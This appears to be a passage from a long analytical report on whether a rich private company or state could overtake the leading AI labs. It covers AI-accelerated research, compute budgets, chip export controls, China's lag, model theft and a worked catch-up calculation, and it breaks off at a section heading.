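Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The pace at which models improve has risen by less than either figure, for two reasons.

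Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to show why. On a logarithmic scale, the growth of effective compute is the sum of the growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency. If each contributes half, doubling the total while training compute grows at the same rate requires algorithmic efficiency to contribute three halves instead of one, so it must grow three times as fast. If algorithmic efficiency starts out contributing two-thirds, it must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, since AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

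The second reason is that writing code faster doesn't make experiments run faster. A test that needs a thousand chips for a week still takes a week. If labour and research compute matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work.

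Staff at Anthropic informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models. This fits surprisingly well, but it isn't strong support. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind for its small sample and its wording, and warned that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

The same arithmetic limits how quickly a leader can pull ahead of an outsider. If AI makes a leader's researchers four times as productive and its research compute stays the same, its methods improve only about twice as fast. Chips for experiments then limit the leader's progress, and a rich outsider can buy those too, as far as supply allows.

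### Using a model before anyone else has it

A leading developer can use a new model for research as soon as it is good enough, months before selling it. An outsider that rents its AI has to wait for the release. How far the wait sets the outsider back depends on how much better each new model is at research.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a first measurement of how much a newer model speeds up research. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Only months separate the two models, so an outsider one model behind would be at roughly this disadvantage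 on such a task. The study was a pilot, and its task had a clear measure of success, which suits AI models unusually well.

Under Greenblatt's formula for research progress, labour that is 1.8 times as productive makes methods improve 1.38 times as fast. If the leaders gain 14 points a year, half of it from better methods, and the outsider matches them in everything except access to new models, the outsider falls behind by about two points a year. If the leaders double their pace and all of the extra gain comes from methods, the gap grows by nearly six points a year.

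Money can remove that handicap. By the same formula, an outsider with about twice the leaders' research compute would make up for being one model behind. If the leaders hold models back for longer, the outsider could be two or three models behind and would have to spend more. The outsider would also need a large budget for running rented models, because the leaders can run their internal models on far more chips than an ordinary customer would pay for.

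### What narrows the lead

Once a leader releases a model, anyone can rent it, and the outsider's researchers get nearly the same help from it as the leader's do. This is the main reason the second process doesn't simply compound. The leader keeps only the advantage it gets from unreleased models, and a rival's release can force it to release those sooner.

Renting is risky because a leader that felt threatened could refuse to serve a challenger. The challenger could then turn to another leader, or run an open-weight model on its own chips and accept being some months further behind. An outsider with a good model of its own can use that instead, as SpaceX did when it used Grok 4.5 to improve the fine-tuning of Grok 4.6.

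Diminishing returns would also help a follower. Leaders need new ideas, which get harder to find, while a follower can use many that others have already found. As Cotra points out, AI has to make researchers more and more productive just to hold progress at its new, faster rate. It may fail to do so in work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Choosing a research direction is a similar task, because success is slow to confirm and hard to score, which makes reinforcement learning difficult to apply.

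There is little sign of a slowdown so far, however. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. These forecasts extend a trend that is only a year old and whose size is uncertain by a factor of two or more. But even moderate acceleration would hurt an outsider badly. A data centre ordered today might open in 2028, and by then leaders with automated research could be improving several times as fast as they are now.

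Governments could narrow the lead by delaying new models, but this clearly helps a follower only if the restriction covers the leader's internal use. An order that stops a leader from selling a model cuts its revenue and gives others time to release one as good. If the leader can still use the model for its own research, though, the order prolongs its exclusive use, and its real lead may grow even as the gap between released models shrinks. The outsider also has to wait longer to rent the model or learn from its outputs.

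### If the leading labs slowed down together

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the essay appeared while METR was still collecting the data that showed Anthropic speeding up. Anthropic hasn't slowed down unilaterally. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it treats pacing as something for developers to coordinate and says it plans to give independent evaluators regular access to its internal data.

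*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has verified them. The companies would then move computing power away from capabilities research. In one example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

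A cap that bound only the leading labs would help a rich outsider catch up. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute from 64% to 19% of the total would slow a lab's progress in methods to about 58% of its former rate, and progress would slow further once the lab had to switch off some of its AI researchers. If the leaders' whole yearly gain fell in that proportion, from 14 points to about 8, an outsider that kept improving by 14 points a year would close a seven-point gap in about fourteen months. Matching the leaders' research would also cost much less, since the same proportional cut would reduce Anthropic's spending on research computing from about $27 billion a year to about $8 billion.

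The outsider's advantage might not last. The leaders would keep their chips and staff and earn more from customers, so they could return to full speed as soon as the agreement ended or a challenger came close. A follower that depends on copying would also slow down, because the leaders would discover less for it to copy. An outsider would need a strong research team of its own to benefit fully.

Larsen and Dean propose verification to address the problem of trust. Audited figures would let a company show its competitors that it really is slowing down, which could encourage them to follow. Audits deal with cheating among companies that take part, but they give a company that stays out no reason to join, especially if it hopes to overtake the others. In the longer term, Larsen and Dean favor regulation. They see the voluntary scheme as a way to gain about a year, during which governments should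 set up something more durable, and they argue that a law would be quicker to write if an auditing system were already in use.

A law could deal with a private outsider fairly easily if it applied to anyone with enough computing power, not just to named companies. A challenger large enough to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI would run at least hundreds of thousands of chips, in data centres that are very hard to hide. But a national law can't bind a foreign government, or a company that such a government protects. The leaders could safely hold back against those challengers only under an international agreement.

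## What a state could do

A company trying to overtake the leading labs can only speed itself up, but a government can also slow the labs down by rationing the resources they need and banning some of their activities. In the catch-up formula, a government can lower v as well as raise u. The American government is best placed to do both, but the leading labs are already on its territory.

### Powers that companies lack

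A state can pay for an AI project out of taxes for years without a product to sell. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because lenders already give the leading developers most of the money they ask for. The state's power to compel matters more, because sites, grid connections and chip deliveries are harder to get than loans.

The US Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. The government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rule and forced homeowners to move. A government using such powers could get chips and electricity ahead of developers such as Anthropic. TSMC can't quickly make more chips, so most of those the state took would otherwise have gone to the labs.

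Export controls do the same to foreign rivals. In June 2026 the US extended them from chips to AI models. In a letter, the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as a controlled "release", though according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions. A government that decides who may use a model can stop a foreign challenger from distilling it or using it for research. Only a few governments have this kind of power over the supply chain. The US has it through Nvidia, Taiwan through TSMC, the Netherlands through ASML, and South Korea through two of the three big memory makers.

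A state can also merge companies, or leave them separate and tell them what to run on their chips.

### How big a national project could get

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, asked what the US could train if it spent as large a share of its GDP as it did on its most famous projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion a year today. Apollo reached 0.8%, or $244 billion. They estimated the largest possible training run as

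run = 0.8 × B × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × p × 2 × 0.4 × t.

B is the yearly budget, and 80% of it pays for hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. In the first year, a dollar buys p = 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP a second, based on an H100 at 16-bit precision. The factor of 2 reflects the faster speed of 8-bit arithmetic, 0.4 is the utilisation, and t is 100 days in seconds. A budget of $244 billion a year allows a run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, and half that budget allows a run half as large.

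As a second method, Berg and Ho added the AI hardware already in the US to the purchases they expected and got 27 million H100-equivalents. Their overall estimate is a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote and roughly two years ahead of the trend. On Ho and colleagues' central slope, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP would score about 28 ECI points higher than one trained with 10^26 FLOP and the same methods, though nobody knows whether the slope holds that far.

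Some of the assumptions are generous. Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, and conclude that electricity would not be the bottleneck. At the efficiency of GB200 chips, they would need about 22 gigawatts. Chips delivered in 2027 will be more efficient, but probably not by the factor of three needed to reach 7.4 gigawatts.

Training data could also be a problem. A run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 630 trillion tokens under Chinchilla scaling, usually taken as 20 tokens per parameter. That is more than forty times what DeepSeek used for pretraining, and the project would have to generate or repeat most of that text.

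Berg and Ho themselves mention other difficulties. Such large orders could raise chip prices, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Developers also need time to test their methods at each larger scale before they risk a run of this size. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected, though it was a far smaller jump in scale.

The estimate is also out of date because private spending has grown so much. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts private AI investment in the US alone at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, 12 gigawatts of GB200 chips would allow a run of about 10^29 FLOP if the company did nothing else for 100 days, which is close to the scale expected of a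 national effort in mid-2025.

### Starting from nothing or taking over the labs

In the project Berg and Ho define, the government pools the private sector's AI resources. Those would include the leading developers' chips, so the project isn't really an outsider.

A project that started from nothing would be much weaker. At the prices Anthropic paid for its data centres and racks, $244 billion buys about six gigawatts a year, or some 7 million H100-equivalents. That is about what Epoch AI expects OpenAI to have at the end of 2026. Because the state would have no customers to serve, it would have a good chance of matching a leading lab's research computing within two or three years, if the chips arrived on time.

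But a state would have no team and no current methods. With methods a year old, it would need about six times the leaders' training compute to make an equally capable model. It would have to hire from the same few labs as Meta and SpaceX did, probably either on government salaries or after a political argument about paying more.

A takeover avoids both problems. Berg and Ho estimate that putting America's AI computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress in scale forward by about a year, even with no extra spending. Staff who stayed would bring their methods with them, but some might leave, just as some refused Meta's offers.

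Buying Anthropic alone would cost over $300 billion, even at only four times its annualised revenue of $81 billion. Directing by law how the leading developers use their chips would cost less, and the government could leave their teams in place.

Either way, nobody would have overtaken the leaders. They would be under new ownership or control, and everyone else would have a stronger competitor to catch. A government that took the labs' chips but built its own team would be closer to a true outsider. It would slow the labs while speeding itself up, but it would waste the know-how that made those chips valuable.

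### How far behind China is

Chinese developers are the strongest challengers outside the US. Most are private companies rather than state projects, but they show how far a large country can get with money and talent when it can't buy chips freely.

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the US. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

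The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar result when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. It chose the benchmarks before seeing any results, and found that DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be about two months. The difference between familiar public tests and less familiar ones explains much of the disagreement.

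| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 100% | 97% |
| Software repair (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Moving programs to another language (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CAISI's own selection) | 71% | 32% |

On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times higher. CAISI is part of the US government, which restricts China's access to chips, so a finding that China is behind serves that government's interests. But CAISI published its scores, and developers can't easily train on the private tests.

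Moonshot's Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimated the lag at less than two months on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. A joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed the model significantly below the frontier at cyber tasks.

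Those lags are measured back to the date when an American model was as good as Kimi K3. scaling01 also calculated how long Chinese developers would need to match the best American model of the time, Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. If the trends continued, they would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its release. A challenger has to close this second gap, which is longer than the first because Mythos Preview was well ahead of anything Chinese developers had.

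Percentages make the race look closer than it is. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap between the US and China in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, and the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). When the best models score above 90% on a test, a few percentage points can separate models that are many months apart, as the first row of the table shows.

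By early December the gap between the best American and Chinese models had widened again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of that increase came from a new version of the index in October, but the gap still grew from 12 points to 18 in the following weeks, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

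### China's chips

A shortage of computing power is the most likely reason. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American lab has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap with the US may be "actually widening". The December scores support this view, although a chief executive who wants more chips has a reason to be gloomy in public.

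American policy on chip sales has changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began case-by-case review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100 (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). The rule caps shipments of any such chip to China at half the volume sold in the US (Federal Register, 2026).

Many better chips reached China illegally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. Part of their evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it goes first, so a server shipped through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal, but average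 prices of $350,000 to $450,000 suggest that many of the servers contained AI chips.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US announced a rule to stop data centres in other countries from providing advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Three people told Reuters that Chinese developers had been rushing to rent foreign capacity before such a rule arrived, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American labs were meanwhile making it harder to train on their models' outputs.

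The shortage is already visible. DeepSeek put daily limits on non-paying users in November, according to Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026). *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tencent said the same month that it would delay its next model, and that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028. A rule only days old can't have caused all of this, so the older restrictions must have had an effect too. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

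Counting chips may understate the problem. A large model runs fast only if it fits in the combined memory of chips with very fast connections between them. A standard server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for roughly a trillion parameters at one byte each. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips as one system and can hold models of around 20 trillion parameters. If this argument is right, a developer with only ordinary servers can't make good use of the largest models, however many servers it owns.

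Kimi K3 shows that the limit is not absolute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so Moonshot must have spread the model over several servers or had better systems than the official rules allow. But according to scaling01, several American developers are working on models of about 10 trillion parameters. RL requires an enormous number of attempts, so training a model that size with it would be very slow on ordinary servers.

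### Whether China could reverse this

The best case for China starts with Huawei, which plans to release its Ascend 960DT chip in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the training version is coming three quarters early, along with a design for linking up to a million processors. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, but that the company makes its own memory and compensates for weaker chips by clustering many of them. If those clusters work well, they would solve the problem of fitting large models.

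Chinese chips can already train a respectable model. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and that within weeks the model was among the three most used on the marketplace OpenRouter. Popularity there depends heavily on price, so this doesn't prove frontier capability.

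Beijing could also pool the country's AI chips. If Nanos and colleagues are right, the smuggled chips alone are equivalent to 1 to 1.8 million H100s, about as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. They are spread over many owners, since dozens of Chinese companies train their own models. If pooling gave the largest Chinese project four to five times as much computing power, as Berg and Ho estimate for the US, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about twofold, and a 36-fold disadvantage to about eightfold.

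Gul thinks that having so many developers is a strength, because China could keep competing if one or two failed. That does help China stay near the frontier, and competition has clearly produced good Chinese models. But passing the leaders in general capability probably requires more chips in one place than any Chinese company has.

Chip production is the obstacle to all of this. Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. BIS said in 2025 that it didn't intend to license expansions or upgrades at foreign-owned chip factories in China. Building a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years even with unrestricted access to the best machines, and China would have to develop many of those machines first.

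Analysts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) and Ng's *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (2026) expect US chip restrictions to hurt Chinese developers now but speed up China's own chip production. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, partly because there are hints in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a bigger push towards advanced AI. This seems right, because a state that can't buy chips abroad can still pay for factories that no private investor would build.

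### Europe and the Gulf

Europe can buy American chips but has planned to buy few of them. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described a plan to spend about €30 billion on seven large computing centres, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. That is somewhat less than Anthropic spends on computing in a year and well below OpenAI's $50 billion.

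The spending comparison is a little unfair, since Europe would own its centres for years while the labs mostly pay rent. But at the prices Anthropic paid, €30 billion would buy a bit less than a gigawatt of capacity. That is about a million H100-equivalents, or around 150,000 in each centre. OpenAI will probably have seven times that total before any of the centres opens. SpaceX's Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, is about twice as big as one of the European centres.

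Europe could afford much more. Its economy is about two-thirds the size of America's, so an Apollo-sized share of it would be around $160 billion a year. Von der Leyen said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and the talent but hasn't shown serious interest in competing.

Europe also lacks a leading developer that could use the chips. France's Mistral is the obvious candidate, but Epoch AI gave its Medium 3 model, from May 2025, an ECI score of 135, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored 147. Newer Mistral models may be closer. Seven separate centres would also be better suited to serving seven research communities than to one enormous training run, and European governments would struggle to agree on a single site and team.

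The United Arab Emirates has oil money and plenty of energy, and since July 2026 the US has allowed its government and certain companies to import advanced AI chips without a licence. In return, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says, the UAE has promised to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. The UAE still needs a research team comparable to Anthropic's, and it depends on chip import permission that Washington could withdraw.

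Hosting a data centre doesn't give a country a model of its own. The tenant decides what the chips run, and Chinese companies have trained models on servers in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. Hosting a laboratory doesn't guarantee control either. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the US and the UK, but Google decides what DeepMind does.

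A host country gets some leverage. It can tax the data centre, insist on a share of the capacity, or seize the chips in an emergency. Seizure would work only once, because no American supplier would replace the chips. A Gulf state or European government that would settle for a share of the profits could instead invest in a lab, as Amazon has.

### Stolen models and stolen methods

States also have intelligence services, and stealing a model would be the fastest way to catch up. A model's weights, or trained parameters, fit in a few terabytes. A state with the stolen weights and the software to run them would have a model as good as the developer's without paying for research or training.

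Distillation takes months and works only on models that a leader sells access to, but a thief could take a model that the leader hasn't released. If the thief published that model, it would rank first for a while. With the weights, the thief could also remove the model's restrictions, train it further, and use it for research without depending on a supplier. Theft might be enough for a government that mainly wants one powerful system, perhaps for cyber operations.

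The advantage would fade quickly, however. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves seven points past a stolen model in six months, and faster if the leaders are still accelerating. The weights don't include the victim's training methods, so the thief would still have to work out how to make the next model, or steal that too. A country short of chips could also run far fewer copies of the model than the victim.

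Stolen methods would stay useful longer for an outsider with plenty of chips, because it could use those methods to train larger models than the victim's. But the methods also lose value. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, methods that are current on the day of the theft are only half as efficient as the leaders' within five months, and a new training run takes up about three of those months.

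A state that stole repeatedly could stay only a few months behind the leaders until they improved their security. To pass them, it would need more computing power than they have or discoveries of its own. Only the US has enough chips to exceed the leaders' computing power, and it doesn't need to steal from companies it can legally command.

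## How long catching up would take: a worked example

Suppose that in December 2026 a private company with no AI lab decides to spend $50 billion a year on overtaking the leading developers. That equals OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. If the company spends $40 billion of its budget renting chips at $2 to $3 an hour, it can pay for 1.5 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. It has no customers, so it can use them all for research and training. The other $10 billion pays for staff, data and everything else.

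These illustrative calculations rest on estimates from earlier sections and on several guesses. They are better for showing which inputs matter than for predicting when an outsider would catch up.

### From the decision to a first model

The outsider can order chips on the first day, while it is still hiring. Renting a million takes about a year, but smaller lots are available much sooner. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that cloud companies often rented out hundreds or low thousands of chips at a few days' notice, which is enough for early experiments. The outsider needs engineers before it can build its software, and it can't start pretraining until it has working software, tested methods and most of the chips.

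gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest pretraining runs. For RL, a rough guide comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario of very fast progress called AI 2027. Dean allowed about seven months for all the training of each of two models, which leaves three or four months for RL. An update can be quicker, since Grok 4.6 followed Grok 4.5 by only five weeks.

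| Step | Months | Basis | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure chips | 6–12 | Usual waits for buying chips or renting a million | Everything before pretraining |
| Assemble a team | 3–6 | Guess; xAI hired a team and released a first model within 2023 | Securing chips |
| Build training software | 6–8 | SpaceX's rewrite | Chips, experiments, data |
| Experiments | 4–7 | Time others took to reproduce o1 and AlphaFold 2 | Chips, software, data |
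| Data and RL tasks | 3–6 | Guess; suppliers often sell by the quarter | Everything before RL |
| Pretraining | 3–4 | Outside estimates | Preparing RL tasks |
| RL | 2–4 | Dean's training periods, Grok 4.6 | Early testing |
| Final testing | 1–2 | Guess | Little |

Hiring, software, pretraining, RL and final testing have to follow one another, so their times add up:

(3–6) + (6–8) + (3–4) + (2–4) + (1–2) = 15–24 months.

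The first model would come out between March and December 2028. Experiments and data work would happen during the software work. Chips would cause a delay only if the team was ready to start pretraining in less than a year.

The range fits past cases fairly well. Meta, which already had a lab and chips, took about fifteen months to pass Google, and xAI took about two years from its founding to Grok 4. The calculations below use 18 months, a little less than the midpoint. The outsider will have spent $75 billion by that point.

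### How far the leaders move in that time

Take a leader whose training run today is 10^26 FLOP, the upper limit for most of the Claude models of 2026. Dean expected the leading company's total computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, which is slightly slower than OpenAI and Anthropic have managed recently. If training runs grow at the same rate, and algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year as Ho and colleagues estimate, the leader's effective compute after 18 months has grown by a factor of

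(3.4 × 6)^1.5 = 6.3 × 14.7 ≈ 92.

On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the growth comes from better methods.

The leader's effective compute grows about 92-fold if the outsider needs 18 months, 43-fold if it needs 15, and about 416-fold if it needs 24. At nine ECI points for each tenfold increase, the 92-fold rise is worth about 18 points. The frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year would give 21 points over the same 18 months, so the two methods roughly agree. An outsider that spent $75 billion to match the best model of December 2026 would therefore release its model about a year and a half too late.

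The leaders may also move faster than this. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that growth on Anthropic's own index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5. If it began one model later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, which shows how little data supports any estimate of the new pace. Doubling the pace would square the growth factor, raising it from 92 to about 8,500.

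### Four versions of the same outsider

In each version below, the outsider trains its first model on 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute of the leader's run today. About 300,000 H100-equivalents could finish the run in 97 days for $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, and the rest of the chips would be free for experiments and RL. A much larger run would be risky for a new team.

The outsider's lead over the leaders' released models is then

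lead in ECI points = 9 × log₁₀( R × a ÷ 6^(m/12) ).

R is the size of the outsider's training run divided by the size of the leader's, m is how many months older the outsider's methods are than the leader's, and a is the gain from any method only the outsider knows. A negative result means the outsider is behind.

| What the outsider has | First model after | R | m | a | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
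| Money alone | 18 months | 1.6 | 18 | 1 | −9 points |
| Money and an experienced team | 15 months | 2.2 | 6 | 1 | −0.5 points |
| Money, a team and a breakthrough | 15 months | 2.2 | 6 | 4 | +5 points |
| Money and a team, while the leaders stand still for a year | 15 months | 7.4 | 3 | 1 | +6 points |

An outsider with only money would remain nine points behind the leaders because its methods would be 18 months old. That gap is about eight months of progress, so the outsider would join the other followers. To make up for its old methods through size alone, it would need a training run of about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.7 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. It could afford the $13 billion to $19 billion in rent, but it couldn't get that many chips in its first year. The formula also overestimates the outsider's performance, because extra pretraining is a poor substitute for missing RL methods.

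With an experienced team from a leading lab, the outsider avoids the months of hiring, starts with current methods and catches up, since a half-point difference is far too small to measure. But this assumes that the team keeps up with most of the leaders' progress after it leaves. If it learned nothing new, its methods would be 15 months old at release and its model about six points behind. Keeping up is possible at first, because the outsider's one to two million chips are comparable to what Anthropic was using for research in the third quarter of 2026. It gets harder each year if the leaders' research computing grows more than threefold and the outsider's budget stays the same.

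A breakthrough that makes training four times as efficient puts the outsider ahead. Epoch AI thinks a developer with too few chips has a chance to overtake only if it invents its own methods. The lead might last four months if others copy the method as quickly as DeepSeek followed o1, or about a year if they are as slow as nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic was with reasoning RL.

The leaders could also respond before copying the breakthrough. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, while Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. Anthropic's index spreads models out more than Epoch AI's, so this 6.9-point gap is probably equivalent to five or six ECI points. Releasing a model with a similar advantage would immediately erase the outsider's lead. The leaders could also train larger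 models. OpenAI could do a run of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks on a tenth of the chips it is likely to have at the end of 2026. Once the leaders had copied the breakthrough and matched the size of the run, the outsider would be about 3.5 points behind. The outsider would therefore overtake the leaders, but probably stay ahead for months rather than years.

The outsider gets its largest lead if the leaders pause for a year. Nobody has come close to pausing for that long. In November 2026, Anthropic unilaterally delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that this is a substantial delay because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". The frontier usually advances 1.6 points in six weeks.

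Even a full year might not produce a lasting lead. If the pause covered training but not releases, the leaders could sell models they had already finished, and most of the six points would disappear. They would also keep receiving new chips, so they could restart with much larger training runs. The outsider would stay ahead only if it used the year to discover methods that the leaders were slow to copy, or if the limits on the leaders continued.

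An outsider with a fixed budget is unlikely to hold a lasting lead in any of the four cases. Dean expected the computing power a dollar buys to grow about 1.4-fold a year, so a developer whose computing power grows 3.4-fold a year has to increase its spending about 2.4-fold a year. To keep up, the outsider would have to raise its budget from $50 billion to about $120 billion in the second year and nearly $300 billion in the third.

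### Where the answer flips

The age of the outsider's methods and the rate of algorithmic progress are the least certain inputs. The next table varies these two inputs for the outsider that has money and an experienced team, and shows the lead in ECI points.

| Age of methods | Twofold progress a year | Threefold | Sixfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +2.3 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
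| 6 months | +1.7 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 12 months | +0.3 | −1.3 | −4.0 | −6.0 |
| 18 months | −1.0 | −3.4 | −7.5 | −10.5 |

If methods improve twofold a year, the outsider draws level when its methods are about 13 months old. That limit falls to eight months at threefold progress, five at sixfold and four at tenfold. A fourfold breakthrough adds 5.4 points to every entry and raises the sixfold limit from five months to more than fourteen. The conversion to ECI points affects the size of the lead but not who is ahead.

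Twofold progress is close to what Patel and Han measured in small pretraining runs with public methods, so it is probably too low for the leaders. Higher rates are more plausible now that AI does part of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks. Davidson still thinks they could appear later. If they did, the leaders' progress would slow, and the outsider could be further behind on methods and still catch up.

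According to 机器之心, Kaplan has suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever training on more than 10^26 FLOP. If the leaders' runs stayed that small, all of the frontier's 14 points a year would have to come from better methods, which would take a 36-fold gain in efficiency a year. The outsider would have ten times the leader's training compute and could match the leader using methods nearly eight months old. So very fast algorithmic progress doesn't always hurt a rich outsider, and it hurts most when the leaders' runs grow as well.

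### What forecasters expected

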